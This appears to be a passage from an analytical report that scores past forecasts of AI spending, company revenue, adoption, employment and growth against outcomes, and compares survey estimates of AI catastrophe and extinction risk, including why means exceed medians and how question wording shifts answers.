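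Barron's checked more than a decade of these forecasts. Analysts have raised their initial estimates for the 2027 fiscal year by an average of 183%, with increases ranging from 78% for Microsoft to 266% for Alphabet. Over the past decade, the average revision was 33% upward, whereas unbiased forecasters would revise down about as much as up. First estimates therefore tended to be too low well before the present boom.

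Analysts start from the companies' own guidance, which explains part of their error. Alphabet told investors that it would spend no more than $190 billion in 2026, then raised the limit to $205 billion in July. An analyst who relied on the first figure would have forecast too little spending even without a modelling error.

Analysts' consensus forecast is that spending will reach about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then barely grow up to 2030. Goldman Sachs has called the 2027 figure "likely too conservative", and if spending beat it by the usual 30–44%, the total would be $1.4–1.6 trillion. But the three past misses all came during one boom, so they are not independent evidence. Analysts wrongly predicted slower growth for both 2025 and 2026, but growth will slow eventually, and spending fell by 3% in 2023. In the third quarter of 2026, four of the five companies that Quiroz-Gutierrez covers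 invested more than their operations brought in, so further growth depends increasingly on lenders and shareholders.

Gartner came closer with its forecast of a broader total. In January 2026 it forecast $2.53 trillion of AI spending for the year, and by November its estimate was $2.75 trillion, about 9% higher. This is an easier test than the one the bank analysts failed, because the total covers many kinds of product, some of which grow slowly, and Gartner produces both the forecast and the estimate of the outcome.

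Forecasts of data centre capacity will take longer to check. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel about the total capacity of the world's largest data centres, which was 36 gigawatts in 2024. The median forecast for the end of 2030 was 92 gigawatts among experts, 86 among superforecasters and 83 among the public. The experts' figure implies growth of 17% a year. The experts answered before most of the 2026 increase in spending plans, so their forecast may well be too low, though some of the money goes on higher prices and replacement equipment rather than added capacity.

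### AI company revenue

Respondents to the AI Digest's survey, who predicted benchmark results well, also forecast the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. Annualised revenue is the latest month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year. The median forecast was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

Epoch AI considered whether respondents had forecast the whole year's revenue by mistake. Of the 33 who explained their answers, nine clearly meant annualised revenue and only two the year's total, so this probably wasn't the main cause. The survey itself supplied a more likely one. It gave $4.7 billion as the starting figure, but the OpenAI part of that dated from August 2024, and by December the three companies' total was nearer $6.4 billion. If respondents simply multiplied the number in front of them, the error splits into two parts:

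Old starting figure: 6.4 / 4.7 = 1.36

Growth in 2025: actual 4.75-fold / forecast 3.4-fold = 1.40

Together: 1.36 × 1.40 = 1.9

A four-month-old figure would then account for nearly half of the forecast error. Epoch AI puts more weight on the growth forecasts, because many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling from $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

Other forecasters made similar predictions. Cotra, who came third in the survey overall, expected about $17 billion. Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024) shows a median of $15.7 billion from only seven forecasters, and a 25% chance of more than $29.8 billion. The result was a moderate surprise under their full distribution, which the median alone would not show.

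The companies' projections of their own revenue were also too low. In mid-2025, Palazzolo and Efrati reported in *It’s Time to Take Anthropic and OpenAI’s Wild Revenue Projections Seriously* that Anthropic should easily pass its "base case" of about $2 billion for the year. By the end of 2025, the company expected about $4.7 billion, according to Timothy B. Lee's *17 predictions for AI in 2026*. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI was budgeting for 2.2-fold growth in 2026 and Anthropic for fourfold or less. Anthropic's annualised revenue then rose from $9 billion to $65 billion in seven months.

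Company leaders tend to predict AI capabilities too early, but they were cautious in forecasting their own sales. This is probably because they lose investors' trust when they miss a budget, while missing a date for AGI has so far done them little harm. A base case is also often a figure that managers expect to beat, so it is a poor guide to their median forecast.

Most revenue forecasts for the end of 2026 are already out of date. *AI 2027* forecast that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Todd compares this with about $65 billion for Anthropic. Cotra gave a median of $110 billion for the three companies in December, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. Superforecasters expected $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic together. Todd's median of $225 billion may be too high.

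Assuming that revenue would grow as fast in 2025 as it had in 2024 would have given a more accurate forecast than the survey did. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, after 3.1-fold growth in 2024. Another year of the same growth gives $20 billion, which is a third below the actual $30 billion but closer than the $16 billion that respondents expected from three companies. Revenue grew almost fivefold in 2025, so the same method gives $141 billion for the end of 2026.

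Bank forecasts of AI revenue are harder to score. Citi estimated in August 2025 that AI would bring in $43 billion that year and $780 billion in 2030, or growth of almost 80% a year. At that growth rate, 2026 revenue would be about $77 billion. The research newsletter Exponential View put the whole generative AI market at an annualised $175 billion in June 2026, but it may not count the same products as Citi. UBS gave no date for its estimate of AI's revenue potential, so no outcome can contradict it.

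### What counts as revenue

In September 2026 many news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached $70 billion. In October, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) corrected this to $50 billion. Reuters' *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated* confirms that the lower figure is for September.

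Anthropic and OpenAI account differently for sales through cloud providers. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for an Anthropic model, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense, whereas OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods follow US accounting rules. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method, because investors wanted comparable figures.

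The correction matters for the superforecasters' $90 billion because the two companies' revenues can be added in several ways. The table uses Anthropic's revenue of $65 billion from the end of July, so the totals for September are probably low. The last row assumes that partners keep the same share of Anthropic's sales as of OpenAI's (20/70, or 29%), but the true share for Anthropic could be quite different.

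| Method | OpenAI, September | Anthropic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company's own method | $50 billion | $65 billion | $115 billion |
| Partner sales in full for both | $70 billion | $65 billion | $135 billion |
| Own share only for both | $50 billion | $46 billion | $96 billion |

The total passes $90 billion by every method, three months or more before the superforecasters' date. Only the timing changes. You and Bye had already counted OpenAI at just over $40 billion in August, so their combined $105 billion did not depend on the mistaken figure. They put the total at about $55 billion at the end of March. If it grew at a steady rate over the next four months, it crossed $90 billion after

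4 × log(90/55) / log(105/55) = 3 months

or around the end of June. Counting only each company's own share, the August total would be $40 billion + $46 billion = $86 billion, which moves the crossing to about September.

A reader who missed the change of method would make a worse mistake about growth. Measured the same way in both months, the figure rose 25% from August to September, but the reader would calculate a 75% rise, from $40 billion to $70 billion. Even the 25% is uncertain, because the companies seldom publish these numbers and the dates of leaked ones are approximate.

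### McKinsey's dates and Gartner's curve

Consultants' long-range forecasts have few outcomes to check yet, but their revisions show in which direction the consultants think they were wrong. Between its 2017 and 2023 reports, McKinsey moved its middle date for automating half of all work activities from 2055 to 2045, which shortened the wait from publication from 38 years to 22.

McKinsey's forecast for language understanding comes closest to a real test. In 2017, McKinsey expected machines to take at least ten years to match a typical person, but six years later it judged that they already had. Over the same period, its estimate of the share of management work that technology could automate rose from 16% to 49%. McKinsey had rated predictable physical work and data processing the easiest to automate, and it underestimated how much office work that depends on language and expertise could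 be automated.

McKinsey's revised middle estimate of 2045 is well inside its original range of 20 years on either side of 2055. The revision shows that McKinsey came to see 2055 as too late, but nobody can yet say whether 2045 is any better.

Researchers have tested Gartner's Hype Cycle more directly. In *The hype cycle model* (2016), Dedehayir and Steinert searched Gartner's records for technologies that had passed through the cycle's stages and found inconsistencies between the records and the model. They suggested that researchers could study peaks and disappointments in expectations without using the cycle itself. For *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), technology investor Michael Mullany reviewed the yearly charts of emerging technologies since 2000. Of more than 200 technologies, only a handful, such as cloud computing and 3D printing, had moved along the curve even roughly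 as expected. More than 50 appeared in only one year's chart.

Mullany's count is somewhat unfair to Gartner, which renames and merges technologies and drops some because its chart has limited space. Even so, the count leaves little reason to treat the path from trough to plateau as a forecast. Gartner placed AI in the trough for all of 2026, but a supplier who took that as a warning of weak sales would have made an expensive mistake, because Gartner's own estimate of AI spending rose 56% that year and the two leading AI companies more than tripled their revenue.

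### Adoption, jobs and growth

Forecasters have also underestimated the use of AI at work, though by less. Most of the LEAP panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, about the same as in late 2024, but Todd puts the actual figure at 5.7%. Use would now have to grow by 26% a year from 5.7% to reach the experts' forecast of 18% for 2030, which is slower than its recent growth.

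A quarter of US businesses now use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. That is enough to rule out the idea that firms would ignore the technology, but adoption is still far from universal four years after ChatGPT's release. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, only 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on operating profit, and that share had not risen. This figure relies on managers' impressions, which may miss a small saving in one department.

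Output per hour in US businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That growth was at the low end of its range over the past two years, so there is no sign yet of an acceleration. AI's economic effect is the only quantity for which a guess of "no change" was right. Todd says that most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and that there has been none.

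Predictions of rapid job losses have the worst record among forecasts whose dates have passed. Hinton's warning about radiologists proved wrong, and general-purpose agents did not join the workforce in 2025 in the way Altman expected. Other predictions are not yet due. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within "a decade or two", a period that ends in 2033. Their estimate concerned what technology could do, so continued employment in those jobs would not by itself refute it. Amodei's forecast of 10–20% unemployment is not due until 2030, and it will be hard to score even then because it describes what AI *could* do.

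Workers with a year's experience or less made up 15% of new hires at the top 15 technology companies in 2019 and 2023, but the share had fallen to 7% when the LEAP panel answered. The median expert expected it to stay near 7% until 2040, while superforecasters expected it to recover to 10%. Some panellists blamed AI for the low share and others blamed the economy. Hiring data may not show which explanation is right, so a panellist could forecast the share correctly but be wrong about the cause.

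Growth forecasts will take longest to test, because most of the disputed effects are smaller than ordinary variation. Karger and colleagues found the same median, GDP growth of 2.5% a year, among economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public. Government and private forecasters usually assume about 2.0% over the medium term. Suppose growth in a single year typically differs from its average by 1.5 percentage points and the differences are independent. The five-year average then typically differs by

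1.5 / √5 = 0.7 points

which is more than the half-point gap between 2.5% and 2.0%. Even complete data for 2030 would leave the two hard to tell apart. Acemoglu's estimate of less than 0.07 points a year from AI is smaller still. Briggs and Kodnani's 1.5 points would be easier to see, but their forecast has no start date. Growth of 10% a year, by contrast, would be obvious within a year or two.

### Who missed what, and by how much

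The table leaves out forecasts that no outcome can yet test.

| Group | Quantity | Direction and size of error |
|---|---|---|
| Bank analysts | Capital spending, one year ahead | Too low; spending was 1.3 to 1.4 times the forecast |
| Gartner | All AI spending in 2026 | Too low; latest estimate 1.09 times the forecast |
| AI Digest respondents | AI company revenue, end of 2025 | Too low; revenue was 1.9 times the forecast |
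| Superforecasters | AI company revenue, end of 2026 | Too low; revenue passed the forecast three to six months early |
| AI companies | Their own revenue | Too low; Anthropic's 2025 revenue was over twice its base case |
| LEAP panel | Work assisted by AI, end of 2025 | Too low; use was 1.4 times the forecast |
| Prominent AI researchers and company leaders | Replacement of workers | Too fast, in the few cases already due |
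| Most forecasters | GDP and employment up to 2026 | About right; no large effect |

Revenue can grow much faster than productivity because a few customers account for much of the spending. You and Bye suggest that revenue growth may have sped up because coding agents became much more useful around the end of 2025. A software company that pays Anthropic ten times as much as last year raises Anthropic's revenue without changing the share of businesses that use AI. The whole generative AI market is also only about a thousandth of the world economy, so even if customers gain several times what they pay, the effect would be too small to distinguish from the usual yearly changes in productivity.

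If the two companies' combined revenue kept tripling every year, it would match today's entire world economy in about six years, a calculation that You and Bye themselves call very naive. Long before then, either revenue growth must slow sharply or forecasts of ordinary economic growth must be wrong. The slowdown may have begun, since combined revenue nearly doubled in the first three months of 2026 but then took about four months to double again.

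## Comparing forecasts of AI risk

Business analysts usually use "AI risk" to mean the chance that a company or its investors will lose money through poor returns, lawsuits, cyberattacks or a fall in the stock market. Surveys of AI researchers often ask about human extinction instead. If both groups report growing worry about AI risk, they may therefore be worried about different things.

### Losses to firms and investors

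The insurer Allianz asks risk specialists every year which risks matter most to businesses. In its 2026 Risk Barometer, AI rose from tenth place to second, behind cyberattacks. The ranking counts how many respondents chose each risk, so it includes no probabilities or financial estimates.

Some figures support the view that AI investment is a bubble. The operators of the largest data centres are spending over four times the generative AI market's annualised revenue, and JPMorgan expects borrowing to fund most data-centre spending up to 2030. If revenue doesn't catch up, lenders and shareholders will bear the loss. Comparing spending with current revenue is a little unfair, because data centres last for years and AI revenue is growing faster than spending. But the gap explains why Gartner warned that more than $3.5 trillion of infrastructure spending could be exposed to write-downs by the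 end of 2030.

Exposure is not a forecast of loss, which needs two more numbers:

Expected loss = amount exposed × chance of a slump × share of value lost in a slump

If a slump had a 30% chance of happening and would destroy 40% of the value, the expected loss on $3.5 trillion would be $420 billion. Both percentages are invented for illustration, and a reader would have to find or guess real ones to compare Gartner's warning with anyone else's.

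Financial risk and the risk of catastrophe can move in opposite directions. If AI stopped improving next year, many data centres might never pay for themselves, but AI would be much less likely to escape human control. An investor who warns of a bubble and a researcher who warns of extinction may therefore hold opposite views about how fast AI will progress.

Some studies combine the two kinds of risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on 272 experts who rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of the risks a more than 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if nothing special is done. With practical safeguards, the number fell to five. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The financial threshold is much easier to reach, because a single very bad hurricane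 can cost $100 billion, while few disasters of the past century have killed a million people.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, surveyed 111 people who work on national security. Most of them expected AGI-like systems within a few years, according to IST's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*. In IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61% thought the chance of an AI catastrophe was at or above the level they would accept to keep the United States ahead in AI. Respondents set their own thresholds, and one person might accept a 0.1% chance and another 20%, so the 61% figure doesn't show how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

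### The catastrophe figures and their questions

The table gives the best-known probabilities beside the event each group judged. AI Impacts put each of its three questions to a different random group of researchers.

| Forecasters | Event | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (1,321 answers) | AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at any time | 5% | 16.2% |
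| AI researchers, 2023 (655 answers) | The same, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| AI researchers, 2023 (661 answers) | The same outcome, at any time, because people cannot control AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | AI reduces the population below 5,000 by 2100 | 0.38% | – |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | The same | 3% | – |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | About 2% | – |
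| AI experts, 2022 tournament | The same | 12% | – |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 (59 answers) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause, before 2100 | 25% | 34% |
| LEAP experts, mid-2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100, if AI progress is slow | 2% | – |
| LEAP experts, mid-2026 | The same, if AI progress is rapid | 10% | – |

A catastrophe that killed 10% of people would cause more than 800 million deaths but fall far short of extinction. As Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out, even a nuclear war would probably leave more than 5,000 survivors in bunkers and remote places. The tournament medians imply that about one AI catastrophe in four or five would end in extinction.

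The questions for AI researchers and safety leaders also cover disempowerment, in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future. Disempowerment would not count in the tournament or on the LEAP panel unless enough people also died. One of the safety leaders put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, so the same person can give very different numbers under the two definitions.

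The safety leaders' 25% covers risks such as nuclear war and engineered diseases as well as AI, because their question didn't mention AI. Most of their comments were about AI, though. They had also chosen to work on threats to humanity's survival, but their answers still varied widely, with the middle half running from 14% to 50%.

The two LEAP figures are conditional, and the panel gave no overall probability to go with them. In the slow scenario, AI is merely a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave a similar rapid scenario a 14% chance. Using their figure, and treating everything else as slow progress, gives

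0.14 × 10% + 0.86 × 2% = 3.1%

The experts' overall figure should be higher, because some of the other 86% is moderate progress, but it should still be below 10%, and therefore lower than the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022. The difference may only reflect who took part, since LEAP's experts include economists and policy researchers as well as people who work on AI.

LEAP's forecasts fit the idea that faster AI progress adds danger without much changing the risk from other causes. If AI progress is rapid, the experts gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, which leaves about 5% for causes other than AI. In the slow scenario, they put the risk from AI at 2%, and the median expert attributed roughly 30% of the total risk to AI. That implies a total of just under 7%, with other causes again making up about 5%. These figures for other causes are only approximate because they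 come from subtracting medians.

Individual researchers often give higher numbers with less detail. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% in September 2026, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if governments don't regulate AI and companies don't agree to slow down.

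Only Hubinger's estimate can be added to the table directly, because a probability of extinction above 10% within a decade implies one above 10% by 2100, which is over three times the tournament experts' median. Irving's estimate can't be added without a date, and Williams's can't be added without the probability that nobody intervenes. If Williams put that probability at 20%, the no-intervention scenario would contribute 14 percentage points to his overall estimate.

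### Why the mean is three times the median

On the first question in the table, the median researcher gave 5%, but the mean was 16.2%. Ten invented answers show how this happens:

0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50%, 70%

The median is 5% and the mean is 16.4%, almost the same as in the survey. The two highest answers contribute 12 of the mean's 16.4 percentage points, and no equally extreme low answers can balance them because nobody can answer below 0%. A worried minority therefore pulls the mean above the middle researcher's answer. Whether the median or the mean is the better forecast depends on how much weight that minority deserves.

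Headlines about AI risk can depend on which average reporters choose and how they describe the outcome. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes a wave of news stories in January 2024 reporting that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The article argues that the survey may have been biased towards alarm. However, reporters had used the lower of the survey's two averages and left out that the figure also covered human disempowerment.

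The median of these risk estimates can jump because people tend to give round numbers. If many researchers answer 5% or 10%, a small change in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10% and make the risk appear to double. The median for the question about losing control was twice that for the broader question, but the mean was only a fifth higher.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports an even larger jump. In March 2026, Kestin and Soares surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard event about Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved from 40–60% to 60–80%, or from 50% to 70% using the midpoints. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer.

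### Smaller harms

In May and June 2026 the LEAP panel also forecast the chance of a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the public at 35%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

Superforecasters usually estimate lower risks than experts, but here their estimate was higher, so they are evidently not sceptical of AI harm in general. The panel most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Forecasters can count past infrastructure failures and cyberattacks, but they have no precedent for AI killing a tenth of humanity.

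The death threshold is easier to meet than the financial one. Even valued at $10 million each, 50 deaths amount to $0.5 billion, or 0.5% of the financial threshold. One airliner crash would be enough if investigators blamed AI, so the answer may depend on how they assign blame when software faults and mistakes by staff and managers all contribute to an accident.

If the event happens, both groups gave even odds that it would come by 2035. They also gave a one-in-four chance by 2031, presumably on the same condition. For experts this works out as

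By 2031: 62% × 25% = 16%

By 2035: 62% × 50% = 31%

These figures are hard to square with *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, whose experts gave 18 separate risks more than a 10% chance each by 2030. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophic outcome would be at least

1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 85%

The risks overlap, so the true figure those answers imply is probably lower. But it is likely still well above 16%, even though LEAP's threshold of 50 deaths is far easier to reach than a million. This may be partly because the 24 risks include inequality, unemployment and environmental harm, which can cost $100 billion gradually without any single event. The experts may also have rated some risks loosely, since putting a probability on 24 different dangers is tiring.

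The panel also forecast cybercrime, which is closer to what business analysts mean by risk. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, an increase of about 27% a year. The table extends that trend and compares it with the experts' median forecasts.

| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress | Trend since 2022 continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | $27 billion |
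| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | $43 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | $87 billion |

By 2031 even the rapid-progress forecast is below the trend. The experts may be right that growth will slow, as it eventually must, but this panel has underestimated fast trends before. They did give a one-in-four chance of losses of $93 billion or more if AI progress is rapid. The totals include crimes unrelated to AI and omit unreported ones, so they are a rough measure of AI's effect. The loss forecasts are still the easiest of the panel's risk forecasts to check, and the first can be checked against the FBI's figures for 2026.

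Some of the harms are political. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. Without that assumption, experts and superforecasters expected little change.

### Very small probabilities

Forecasters agree more closely when they can count past cases. In the 2022 tournament, centuries of records on natural epidemics suggested about a 20% chance of a major one by 2100. Allowing for better medicine, experts gave 8% and superforecasters 4%. The two groups differed by a factor of two on epidemics, but by a factor of eight on extinction from AI. There are no past cases of AI causing extinction, so each forecaster has to estimate the probability from arguments.

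People also handle small probabilities badly. Someone who believes the chance is 0.1% and writes 1% has made a tenfold error, though it feels like a rounding. Careless answers do even more damage to a mean. Suppose 95% of respondents believe the chance is 0.1%, and the other 5% don't think about it and write 50%:

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 50% = 2.6%

The group's mean is then 26 times what nearly everyone in it believes.

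The most extreme evidence comes from a 2023 experiment by Karger and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues describe in their paper on the 2023 AI Impacts survey. College graduates estimated the risk of human extinction from AI, and some of them first saw the odds of other rare events as examples. Seeing the examples lowered the estimates by a factor of nearly a million. AI researchers are more used to numbers and would probably shift less, though no one has run the same test on them. Researchers who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates, so examples are unlikely to bring theirs close to zero.

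Smaller changes of wording affect researchers too. Extinction caused by a failure to control AI can't be more likely than extinction caused by AI in any way. Yet in 2023, researchers asked about extinction from control failure gave a mean probability of 19.4%, compared with 16.2% from those asked about extinction from AI in general. With samples of this size, a gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Naming a cause seems to make the outcome easier to imagine. The 100-year limit had little effect, which could mean that researchers expect any disaster within a century or that they paid little attention to the deadline.

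Before the talk, the Harvard audience's median estimate was ten times the researchers' on nearly the same question. Kestin and Soares had told the audience to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded", which rules out government intervention. The audience had also chosen to attend an evening event about a book with an alarming title. After an hour of talk and discussion, 60% of those who knew little about the subject raised their estimates. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. Estimates that change this much in an hour are a weak basis for policy, though they may become more stable as people learn more.

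News about AI has had little effect on some groups' forecasts of risk. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers moved their date for HLMI 13 years earlier, but their mean probability of extinction or disempowerment rose only from 15.7% to 16.2%. The Forecasting Research Institute contacted some tournament participants again in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, and Astral Codex Ten reports that most kept their forecasts. But Metaculus users responded to the same year of news by raising their estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe from 6% to 15%.

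It might seem that time will show who was right, but survival is very weak evidence. If AI hasn't caused extinction by 2100, the superforecasters will have given that outcome a 99.62% chance and the experts 97%. The ratio is

0.9962 / 0.97 = 1.027

A reader who thought the two groups equally likely to be right would then favour the superforecasters by 50.7% to 49.3%. For the odds to reach 20 to 1 in their favour, humanity would have to survive about 112 separate cases like this one. If AI does cause extinction, nobody will be alive to evaluate the forecasts.

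Asking more respondents doesn't solve the problem. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI models from 33 developers answered the first AI Impacts question. Their typical answer, 10%, falls between the researchers' median and mean. Developers train these models on much of the same published text, including news of the earlier surveys, so the answers represent far fewer than 241 independent opinions.

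### Dangerous abilities: forecasts with known outcomes

Forecasts of dangerous abilities, unlike forecasts of extinction, can be scored within a year or two. OpenAI rates the danger its models pose in several areas as low, medium, high or critical. At the start of 2025, the 421 people in the AI Digest's survey forecast whether four of these ratings would rise by the end of the year. Epoch AI reports the results.

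| Area | Change in rating | Median forecast | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category | – |

The three scores average 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 someone would get by always answering 50%. The respondents' forecasts were on the correct side of 50% for cybersecurity and autonomy, and the poor average is mostly due to the biological and chemical forecast. Their written reasons suggest that they correctly doubted whether AI would invent new kinds of threat, but underestimated how much it could help people without expert training.

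Three-quarters of these forecasters gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction, yet they underestimated a specific danger one year ahead. Being pessimistic about AI in general evidently doesn't make someone good at forecasting particular risks.

Three questions about one company are a small test. OpenAI also decides its own ratings, so respondents had to predict how cautious it would be as well as what its models could do. A company could raise a rating because a model is clearly dangerous or because it can't rule the danger out. It can also change the scale before the forecast comes due, as OpenAI did when it dropped a category.

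In a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, biology experts and superforecasters both drastically underestimated how much AI could help in biology, according to Epoch AI. Most of the experts didn't expect AI to match a leading team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving until after 2030, but a model had already done so by the time the institute published the study.

This mistake also affects the experts' risk estimates. Their median forecast for a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% once AI reached that level on the test. AI had already reached it, so by their own reasoning the higher figure applied, unless new safeguards reduced it. Forecasters who correctly judge how dangerous an ability would be can still underestimate the risk if they expect the ability to arrive years later than it does.

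Superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk may be too low for the same reason, but a disaster requires more than an AI ability. Someone also has to misuse it or lose control of it, and defences have to fail. Nobody has yet scored enough forecasts of those later steps to know whether people tend to overestimate or underestimate their likelihood.

### Whether to slow down

Instead of a probability, surveys often report what researchers worry about or want. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% of respondents said slower AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 27% said the current speed would, and 38% said faster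 progress would.

The two results don't measure a shift in opinion towards caution, although there may well have been one. AI Impacts asked about all AI progress worldwide and didn't offer stopping as an answer. A researcher could want companies to pause their most powerful models and still want faster progress in medical AI. "Slowing or stopping" also combines people who would like a few more months of testing with people who want a ban. Different kinds of researchers may also have answered the two surveys.

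In a 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, about four in ten researchers opposed developing AI as fast as possible, while 29% were in favour, according to Tech Brew (2025). The same team also asked researchers the open question "What worries you most about AI?" *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, draws on answers from more than 4,000 researchers and concludes that extinction is not the main worry for most of them.

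That conclusion is compatible with a median extinction risk of 5%. People tend to answer an open question with whatever comes to mind first, and they can worry most about something likely, such as misinformation, while thinking something far worse has a small chance of happening. When AI Impacts gave researchers a list of 11 dangers in 2023, 86% thought that false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. The open question avoids suggesting extinction to people who had never considered it, but it doesn't measure how likely respondents think extinction is.

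Researchers' preferences are also a poor guide to what governments will do. The LEAP panel forecast government action directly, and both experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order didn't count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released both models.

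## Finding out why forecasters disagree

Two forecasts can use the same dates, definitions and statistics and still be far apart. People often explain such gaps by saying, for example, that company leaders have something to sell or that economists don't understand AI. Explanations of this kind can be tested, and researchers have now tested the two below. If people disagree because they expect AI to improve at different speeds, they should agree once someone tells them how good it will be. If they disagree because they haven't heard each other's arguments, a few weeks of discussion should bring them closer.

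### The spread of growth forecasts

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 published estimates of how much AI will add to yearly economic growth. They range from Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points to 30 points from Epoch AI's GATE model. Twelve of the 14 are below 3 points, so two estimates account for most of the range.

Those two figures are model results under particular assumptions rather than forecasts in the ordinary sense. Korinek and Suh's model gives growth of 18% a year if AI can do all work within 20 years. GATE gives 30% by 2035 with its default settings, but its lead author, Ege Erdil, has written that he doesn't expect such growth in the United States over the next ten years. Both figures are growth rates for the whole economy, so AI's own contribution would be a few points smaller.

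Several of the low estimates agree partly because they are versions of one calculation. The International Monetary Fund's estimate of 0.2 points for Europe uses three of Acemoglu's inputs, the Penn Wharton Budget Model's estimate of 0.15 points uses one of them, and the European Central Bank's estimate of 0.29 points uses his method.

In a passage that Karger and colleagues quote, the economist Cunningham concluded that the disagreement is "about the AI, not about the economics". His own collection gives some reason to doubt this. In Aghion and Bunel's main case, AI is cost-effective for 30% of tasks and adds 0.68 percentage points a year to productivity growth. In GATE, growth may exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of useful tasks, a gain more than twenty times as large from the same share of tasks.

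Aghion and Bunel assume that AI cuts the labour cost of those tasks by 40%, while in GATE machines do them entirely. That difference is partly about AI, but GATE also includes the economic assumption that investment in computing can rise above a tenth of world output.

### What forecasters expect from the same AI

Karger and colleagues tested Cunningham's claim by asking people to forecast the economy for a given level of AI. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Of the AI experts, 27 worked at AI companies and 25 at US think tanks and research institutes. The survey took eight hours on average.

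It described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030. With slow progress, AI is a capable assistant that can write a literature review as well as a good PhD student. With moderate progress, it can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. With rapid progress, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, shrinks years of research into months or days, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory. An ability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as a person, whether or not anyone was using AI for it.

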